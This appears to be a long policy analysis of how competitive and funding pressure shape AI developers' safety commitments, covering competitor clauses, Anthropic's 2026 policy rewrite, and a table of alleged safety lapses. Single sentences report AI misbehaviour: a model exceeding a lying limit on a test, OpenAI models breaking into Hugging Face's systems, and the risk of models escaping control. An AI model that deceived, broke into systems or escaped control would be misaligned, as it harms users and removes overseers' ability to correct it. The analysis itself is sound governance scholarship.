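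According to Williams and colleagues, a developer must complete three steps to show that total risk would not rise. The first is to show that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. This is difficult to establish even for a developer's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still determining whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published results, which may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards without good reason.

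A company invoking such a clause must also show that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others operate before release, so an outsider cannot detect them from the model's behaviour. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. The company therefore risks underestimating its rival's safeguards. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried, could help.

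Finally, the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

- **Awareness:** attackers already know about the rival's risky model.
- **Low switching costs:** they can start using it with little trouble. Moving from a commercial service to a model they must run themselves could be a considerable obstacle.
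- **No complementarities:** they gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

Suppose ten groups want to build a biological weapon, and six of them know about the rival's model and can run it. If the developer of a much better-known model removes its filters, the other four groups get help too. The rival's model had made the filters less valuable, but they still kept those four groups from getting help.

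The harm from accidents, by contrast, depends mostly on how many people use a risky model. If one chatbot already gives dangerous health advice, a second that does the same will still harm additional people.

The argument is weakest for loss of control, where a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two such models could double the probability. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, with two models and 9.6% with ten. The chance would be lower if the models shared flaws, because their failures would tend to coincide. But escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

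OpenAI's clause still covers all three of its risk areas, including AI that speeds up AI research, where a major concern is that humans could lose control. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out most uses of the clause in that area. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, when strict safeguards put it at the greatest competitive disadvantage. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could reinforce a company's existing tendency to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

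Even perfect assessments would not prevent what critics call a race to the bottom. If every developer may adjust to the least careful one, a single company can lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival is meant to prevent this, but it only partly does. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, most developers are at 8, and a newcomer releases a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 but not to 2, so its clause would not lead companies to keep undercutting each other, but it would still allow most of the drop from 8 to 2. Under Anthropic's 2024 wording, a company could have dropped to 2 or below.

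Standards could also erode slowly. None of the companies quantifies a "meaningful" or "small" increase in risk. If ten decisions each raised total risk by 2%, the combined increase would be about 22%, even if each one looked harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep".

Other industries also use existing risks as a baseline, but usually to set a minimum standard. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

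### What a competitor clause is evidence of

Competitor clauses fit the pressure explanation, because a company that writes one expects that its rivals' behaviour could change what it is willing to do. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's clause came shortly after reports that the company had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4, which also suggests that it was in a hurry. But none of the frameworks mentions the fear of losing ground to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic justify their clauses entirely in terms of risk, so the commercial motive is an inference.

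The clause could instead reflect a disposition to plan for exceptions, since a company that takes its promises lightly might well give itself ways out in advance. But OpenAI could already rewrite its framework whenever it liked, without confirming anything about a rival or keeping stronger safeguards than the rival's. A clause with five conditions is a rather demanding way out for a company that only wanted freedom to act. Very different companies also adopted similar wording, so the existence of a clause is poor evidence about the character of any one of them.

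Such a clause may also be candid. Every developer probably has a point beyond which it would give up safeguards that its rivals lack, and companies without a clause may simply not have written this down. OpenAI's later policy proposals fit this reading. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers and for government measures that change their incentives. Such appeals require little of OpenAI, however, until a government proposes a rule that would delay its own products.

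How a developer uses its clause would be much better evidence. The most informative case would be a dangerous model that anyone can download, released by a small company that takes no customers from the large developers. Such a model raises the baseline risk at least as much as a commercial rival's would, but it puts little commercial pressure on anyone. A developer that ignored such models and invoked its clause only after launches that threatened its sales would probably be responding to competition. A developer that was candid about its limits would treat both kinds of model alike and publish its evidence.

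A developer disposed to seek exceptions might invoke the clause on weak evidence, skip some of its conditions, or keep its safeguards low after the rival had improved. The case for this explanation would be stronger if other developers with similar clauses faced the same rival and did not invoke theirs. Restoring safeguards once the rival improved would be evidence against such a disposition, but it would not help distinguish pressure from candour, because it is expected under both explanations.

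It is hard to tell why a company has not used the clause. The trigger may never have occurred, the company may prefer to rewrite its rules, or it may fear lawsuits. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it cannot easily argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

If OpenAI used the clause and met every condition, that would be a lapse, because it would be using an exception to its commitment, but not a breach. It would be a breach if OpenAI lowered its safeguards without telling the public, or to a level no better than the rival's. Adding the clause in April 2025 was itself a weakening, since the 2023 framework had no such exception, even though OpenAI strengthened other parts of the framework at the same time.

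If a rival's model keeps Meta's model below the critical threshold under Meta's test, Meta can release its model without breaking, changing or making an exception to any rule. There would be no lapse to count, so a count of lapses could make Meta look more reliable than OpenAI, even if both companies had accepted weaker safeguards because of the same rival.

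## When a developer says competition was the reason

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and said publicly that competition was a large part of the reason. This was an actual weakening of a commitment, whereas competitor clauses only describe what a developer might do. Anthropic's account closely matched the pressure explanation, but a company under criticism has an obvious motive to blame its situation.

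### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 has been in force since May 2025 and mainly guards against people with basic scientific training using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. More capable models would have needed higher levels.

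Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the pause commitment or the higher levels. It lists protecting model weights from theft by governments only as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. The company also dropped a smaller promise to show in writing, once a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, how it had contained the risks.

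Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against dangerous requests, access controls and measures against theft, and it still promises to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the update appears to weaken only the commitment to stronger safeguards in the future.

The new policy adds a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must both approve the report.

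Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. It has met several. One was to build an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters, at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for bypassing them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the method in October 2026, almost three months early.

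Appendix A, the part most relevant to competition, contains three commitments that depend on rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead:** it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no rival soon will. | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
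| **Rivals are careful:** every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| **A rival has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix contains no promise for the case where rivals are level with Anthropic and at least one of them is careless. Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

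Anthropic has published four more versions without changing these commitments, and its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which Anthropic presented as a clarification. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

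Changes to the definition of "highly capable" may matter more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. The second comparison is new and makes the threshold harder to reach, so the two promises to delay could take effect later.

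### The collective action argument

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but nobody wants to do so alone. Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that society should care about the total risk from all developers, not the risk from any one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a TIME interview in which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to stop if others went ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

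Mowshowitz objects that the new policy permits far more than that. The old exception applied only if a rival had passed a danger threshold or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic could pass one first, when the risk it adds might be large. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead only partly addresses this, because the promise covers only highly capable models. The objection seems right, since the policy sets no limit on how much risk Anthropic may add.

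Anthropic also assumes that its rivals would not stop if it did. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite he led, Karnofsky (2026) says he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Mowshowitz replies that endorsing this reasoning leaves other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

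The assumption may therefore be partly self-fulfilling. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. If each company would slow down as long as the other did, they need assurance that the other will. But if Karnofsky is right about the companies trailing them, an agreement between these two would not be enough.

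The company argues that the world would be less safe if it fell behind, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company could no longer do useful safety research. Mowshowitz quotes a reply by the writer Garrison Lovely, who says a company can never decide to leave the race if it thinks the race is better with it taking part. The company's argument does lack a clear stopping point. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has described them in a private document, so outsiders cannot hold the company to them.

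Governments could solve the problem by binding every developer, but Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to do so soon. Williams and Freund answer that the company should then push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seem weaker than its own argument requires. Another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, I.M.J. McInnis, argues that political will partly depends on what developers tell the public. If the head of Anthropic called a pause possible and desirable, more politicians might support one.

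The last step is that a firm promise can be worse than a flexible one. Karnofsky worries that rigid commitments could force a company into costly choices that nobody thinks are good for the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, responds that commitments exist so that people can rely on them when conditions are bad. Many people did rely on Anthropic's policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company.

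Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part. So Anthropic may have been wrong to let people believe in the promise for more than two years, even if it was right to drop it in 2026.

Williams and Freund give a mixed verdict. They first reacted rather negatively, because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open change with more reporting to either pausing and falling behind or using the company's old exception, which would have tempted it to understate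 the risk it was adding. They say the change's overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond. Their verdict is about whether the change was wise and leaves open whether competition caused it.

### Facts that complicate the explanation

Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". The sentence remains in version 3.4. So the company weakened its rules in response to pressure it expected, not because a rival's launch had left it with a finished model and unfinished safeguards. Expected pressure can still change a decision, but the explanation is harder to check, since a company can always say that it expects competition.

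Anthropic had reportedly raised $30 billion earlier that month, so an urgent need for capital is an unlikely cause, although its new investors may have expected fast growth.

The timing does not point to any particular rival either. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Thomas says staff were discussing something similar a month earlier. A launch in early 2026 could have hurried the final decision but not started the process. Steady competitive pressure over the whole period remains a possible explanation.

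Anthropic's own progress may have mattered more. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating junior research work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold, along with the requirement to produce a written case if a model crossed it. Anthropic had just published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covers some of the same ground, so it was not simply avoiding the work, even if the change could look like an escape from a rule that was about to apply.

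The company also gave reasons other than competition. Readers can sort these by whether they would matter to a developer with no rivals.

- **Ambiguous tests:** These would trouble any developer. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, and longer studies finish only after more powerful models are available.
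- **Infeasible security:** The research organisation RAND calls its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". A developer without rivals could wait years for it. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and a long wait would have put them behind.
- **Perverse incentives:** The pressure Karnofsky described to declare models harmless would partly apply to any developer. One without rivals would also lose sales during a pause, but it would not lose customers to anyone else.
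- **Political climate:** This matters largely because regulation would have bound competitors too, so it is mostly part of the competition argument.

Karnofsky puts less weight on competition than Kaplan does. He writes that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that he never thought unilateral pause commitments were a good idea. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". A company could take that view even if competition were fairly mild.

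Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also opposed a pause in AI development for reasons that would apply even to a company with no competitors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is about competition, as he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. But he also cites the great benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

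Competition does not explain why Anthropic made the promise, since it already had rivals in 2023. The company says it knew then that the highest safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be coordinating by the time it needed those safeguards. On this account, Anthropic was partly betting on government coordination that did not come in time.

Critics see Anthropic's retreat as part of a habit rather than a response to competition. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the scaling policy became the company's main claim to safety when it abandoned this idea. Two retreats in the same direction are some evidence of a habit, but both happened under competition, so they do not show what the company would have done without it.

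### How much a stated reason proves

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that competition caused the change and that it was only an excuse. If it was the cause, Anthropic would very probably say so, perhaps with a probability of 0.9. If it was an excuse, Anthropic might still cite it with a probability of 0.7, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. Once the company has cited competition, the probability that it was the real cause is:

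(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The statement raises the observer's estimate by only six percentage points. An estimate of 20% would rise to 24%, and one of 80% would rise to 84%. The statement is weak evidence because sincere and insincere companies would both probably make it. These probabilities are only illustrative. If an insincere company would cite competition just 30% of the time, an estimate of 50% would rise to 75%.

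Kaplan's interview, the policy and the announcement all came from one company explaining one decision, so repeating the statement across them adds little evidence. Admissions against the company's interest are more informative. Karnofsky's claim that the old policy was badly designed, for example, blames Anthropic, so it is a poorer excuse than competition and somewhat more credible as a real reason.

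Internal documents from before the decision would be better evidence, especially if their writers did not expect to publish them. A hypothetical example is a 2025 memo that estimates how many customers Anthropic would lose to rivals during a six-month pause and recommends dropping the commitment for that reason. If such a memo were 60% likely to exist if competition was the cause, but only 10% likely if it was an excuse, finding one would raise the probability that competition was the cause from 50% to 86%. A thorough search that found nothing would lower it from 50% to 31%.

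Appendix A also offers a way to test the explanation against the company's later behaviour. If fear of rivals was the real reason, Anthropic should accept delays when it has a clear lead and tighten its safeguards when its rivals do. If it found new reasons not to delay in those situations, competition would look more like an excuse. Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead and whether a model is highly capable, so outsiders would need access to those judgements to apply this test.

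A company that lets its safety commitments lapse only because of its rivals should welcome rules that bind them all. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. In December, Kaplan published data on Anthropic's training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said he was eager to work on shared measures for pacing. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but like OpenAI's appeals for collective action, it is weaker evidence than support for a specific law that would delay the company's own next model.

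Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and sacrifices something important by doing so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. It is too early to know whether this meets his condition. A long halt with such a sacrifice, while rivals kept releasing models, would also weaken Anthropic's explanation, because it would show that the company could bear more competitive pressure than it claimed in February.

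## Whether lapses follow rival launches and funding pressure

If competitive pressure causes lapses, they should cluster after rivals' launches or when a developer needs money. The table lists ten of the better-documented cases since May 2024, most of which the developers dispute. It counts only new top models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as rival launches. It leaves out smaller models, single features and new modes of existing models.

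| Date | Lapse or alleged lapse | Nearest earlier rival launch | Nearest earlier funding event | Did insiders blame competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o after about a week of safety tests and publishes its safety report 87 days later. | Meta's Llama 3, 25 days before | None close | Yes, anonymous staff |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI reaches the Seoul deadline with only a draft framework. | Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 days before | $6 billion raised, 7 weeks before | Not known |
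| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 26 days before | None; its parent company, Alphabet, is very profitable | Not known |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report. | Meta's Llama 4, 9 days before | $40 billion round, 14 days before | Not known |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 after giving testers only days. | Llama 4, 11 days before | The same round, 16 days before | Yes, anonymous sources |
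| 9 July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report. | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 48 days before | $10 billion raised, about a week before | Not known |
| Late August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeds the company's own limit on lying. | OpenAI's GPT-5, about 3 weeks before | The same $10 billion, about 8 weeks before | Not known |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its framework required. | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the same day | Large round under negotiation | Not known |
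| 12 February 2026 | Google upgrades Gemini's Deep Think mode without publishing new risk tests. | Claude Opus 4.6, 7 days before | None | Not known |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment. | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 days before | $30 billion raised, 12 days before | Yes, the company itself |

### Cases that insiders linked to competition

The most detailed inside account concerns GPT-4o, OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for that reason, but this time she said the date could not change. The article's sources said OpenAI had chosen 13 May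 to draw attention away from Google's developer conference, which started the next day.

OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. In a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, a member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". Company leaders had agreed in April that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. According to the same report, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun.

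According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found signs after the launch that GPT-4o was too persuasive for release under the framework. OpenAI attributes this finding to a flaw in those later tests. The company's safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), is dated 8 August, and outside testers had continued working until late June. It is easier to establish that the report was late than that the tests failed.

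In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess o3, its new reasoning model, whereas GPT-4 had six months of testing. Sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had also promised to have experts train its models further to see whether someone could adapt them for misuse, such as making biological weapons. The newspaper found that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. One current tester called the shorter testing period "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

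OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that no common standard requires the special tests. If software now does much of the work, test quality fell less than the drop from six months to a few days suggests. Unlike automation, the sources' account explains why OpenAI skipped the special tests on newer models.

The clearest written evidence of competitive pressure comes from a case without a known lapse. On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted more resources for improving ChatGPT as competition from Google and others increased. Chelsea_Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI then moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th.

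*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees had asked for GPT-5.2 to be released later so they could improve it. Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red. Nobody has named a safety commitment that OpenAI broke in launching the model. The projects it is known to have delayed were commercial, including advertising and AI agents (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025).

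Intense pressure therefore does not always produce a lapse that outsiders can see. OpenAI may have had enough time to test GPT-5.2 properly, or it may have cut tests without anyone telling a reporter. Any fair assessment of the pressure explanation should include this case, but a list compiled by looking for lapses leaves it out.

### Cases without an inside account

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet. It had promised the White House that it would publish a safety report for each major release that went beyond the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found no such report two weeks after the launch. Google said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini gave a different explanation, that the company considered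 the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

A six-page report followed three weeks after the launch, and a longer one in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google said it was meeting the commitments and had tested the model thoroughly. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model, because otherwise a company could postpone its report indefinitely by calling a release a preview.

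Two outside experts, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, blamed a rush to compete. They had no inside knowledge of Google's decision, so their view is an informed guess. Google had tested the model and still had to publish the results. A team might put that off because it was hurrying to launch or because it thought nobody would mind.

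OpenAI's stated reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1 was unrelated to rivals. It said the model was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. When CyberScoop asked for details, the company pointed to its 2023 promise to focus on models more powerful than any in the industry, according to the outlet's article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The White House commitments had a similar limit, so the missing report may not be a lapse.

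The decision still had a downside for customers. The security company SplxAI ran over 1,000 simulated tests and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI also rewrote its Preparedness Framework the same week. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticized the new version for no longer requiring tests of models that had received further training. A general retreat from testing and reporting would explain both events just as well as any rival's launch would.

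xAI accounts for three rows. Besides missing its framework deadline, the company launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes. The complete framework that xAI (2025) published in August barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

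Only xAI's missed deadline for its framework came within two weeks of a rival's launch. The deadline had been set nine months earlier, so Google's launch five days before it could hardly have caused the delay. Ordinary competitive pressure over those months might have caused it, if xAI had assigned the people who could write a framework to its models instead.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about the wording of a rule. The company rated the model "High" for cyberattacks, and Gallagher writes that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its users' or developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the rule was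 clear.

Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google's upgraded Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start.

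### Funding as a separate source of pressure

Four of the ten lapses came within a month after a developer raised money. But a company that has just received $40 billion needs money less than it did a month earlier, so the pressure to impress investors should be strongest before a deal closes. The last funding event before a lapse is therefore often the wrong one for testing whether funding pressure contributed to it.

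OpenAI's o1 is the best example of pressure before a funding deal. OpenAI launched the model on 12 September 2024, while it was trying to raise as much as $7 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman insisted on a quick release largely to prove to investors that OpenAI's models were still better than its competitors'. Many teams thought o1 was not ready, and one group was still refining it for safety and usefulness after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously.

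The table does not include the o1 case because the account mentions no specific commitment that OpenAI broke. The case also shows how hard it is to separate funding pressure from rivalry, because the investors reportedly wanted to see a lead over rivals.

Google's two lapses show that a developer can lapse without needing outside capital, since Google can pay for its models from its parent company's profits. Meta is also profitable, and The Midas Project (2025) found that it was among the majority of Seoul signatories that had not met every part of their promise by February 2025. Critics later found its safety report on Llama 4 too short. Google and Meta still compete for users and staff, so these cases do not count against rivalry as a cause.

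The most disputed case of 2026 occurred ahead of a share offering by OpenAI. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the change as streamlining before it went public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* says the offering could value the company at $1 trillion.

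OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin on 18 August, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin's article adds that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team has a complete overview any more.

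Whichever account is right, the reorganization is a lapse only if OpenAI then failed to carry out tests or safeguards it had promised, and there is no claim in either account that it did. Specialists who work closer to the people building a model might catch problems sooner, but they might also find it harder to stop a launch their own managers want.

The offering is only one possible cause. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems weeks earlier, which could have prompted a reorganization at any company. Several executives were also leaving, including the previous head of safety, and according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), insiders saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. OpenAI had also broken up similar teams before. Its Superalignment team ended in 2024, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment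 team* reports that the company moved the mission alignment team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026. The reorganization may therefore reflect a habit rather than the offering, although OpenAI needed large amounts of capital throughout the period, so funding pressure could have contributed to the earlier cases too.

### How often launches and lapses coincide by chance

Six of the ten lapses came within 14 days after a rival's launch, but launches could be frequent enough for this to happen by chance. If five rivals each make a notable launch every two months, a developer faces 30 launches a year, or an average of about 1.15 every 14 days (30 × 14/365).

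If launches occur independently and at a steady average rate, the probability that a given 14-day period contains none is e^(−1.15), or about 32%. The probability that a random date falls within 14 days after at least one launch is therefore:

1 − e^(−30×14/365) ≈ 68%

If the ten lapses had fallen on random dates, about seven would have followed a launch that closely. In the table, six did, so on this assumption the lapses show no tendency to follow launches.

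However, the strict definition used in the table probably gives a developer about 15 launches a year, not 30. The comparison also depends on how long a launch could plausibly affect a rival's decisions.

| Time since a rival's launch | Expected by chance with 15 launches a year | Expected by chance with 30 launches a year | Lapses in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 25% | 44% | 4 of 10 |
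| Up to 14 days | 44% | 68% | 6 of 10 |
| Up to 30 days | 71% | 92% | 9 of 10 |

With 15 launches a year, the lapses fall only slightly closer to launches than they would by chance. Ten random dates would include six or more within 14 days of a launch about 24% of the time.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence for the pressure explanation, because it treats the ten lapses as independent. GPT-4.1 and o3 came out two days apart, after the same rival launch and the same funding round. Three more lapses fell in February 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models within two weeks. Excluding that month, only three of the remaining seven lapses fell within 14 days of a launch, and one of those was xAI's missed deadline, which the summit had set.

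Small changes to the definition of a launch also affect the result. OpenAI added a new image mode to ChatGPT on the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Transformer wrote that the feature "completely stole the thunder" from Google's model. If it counted as a launch, seven of the ten lapses would fall within 14 days, close to the 68% expected with 30 launches a year. An analyst who chose the definition after seeing the lapses could make the pattern look stronger or weaker.

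The nearest launch may not be the most threatening one either. Llama 4 came out shortly before GPT-4.1 and o3, but OpenAI was probably more worried about Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model had come out less than two weeks before Llama 4, and Transformer said it was, by many accounts, the best in the world.

These results do not rule out competitive pressure as a cause of lapses. If pressure is high all year, lapses will be common all year and will not cluster after particular launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to its release notes, a month after GPT-5.3-Codex. With several companies releasing models that often, there are few periods without a recent launch to use for comparison.

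### Reporting bias and chosen release dates

The table contains only lapses that somebody noticed and reported. Outsiders look for a safety report when a model comes out, and eight of the ten lapses date from the developer's own model launches. If a company stops checking a security control in a month without a launch, outsiders probably won't find out.

Uneven reporting can make lapses seem to follow rival launches when the two are unrelated. With 30 launches a year, about 68 of 100 randomly timed lapses would fall within 14 days after a rival's launch and 32 would not. If journalists discovered half of the first group but only a quarter of the second, they would report 34 lapses from the first and 8 from the second. About 81% of reported lapses would then fall soon after a launch, even though launches had no effect on them.

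The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A big launch by a rival takes up reporters' time, so a missing document at another company might get less attention that week. The Gemini 2.5 Pro case received plenty of coverage despite the launch of ChatGPT's image mode, but there is no way to count the cases that went unnoticed.

The accounts of motive have a similar problem. Staff who think a launch was rushed have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied colleagues do, and reporters already writing about an AI race are likely to ask about rivals. The "not known" entries in the table therefore don't mean that competition was absent from those decisions.

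Release dates are also hard to interpret because developers choose them with rivals in mind. GPT-4o is the clearest case. The table counts it against the pressure explanation because it came out 25 days after the nearest earlier rival launch. But if the sources are right, OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference the following day, which the table leaves out because it covers only earlier launches.

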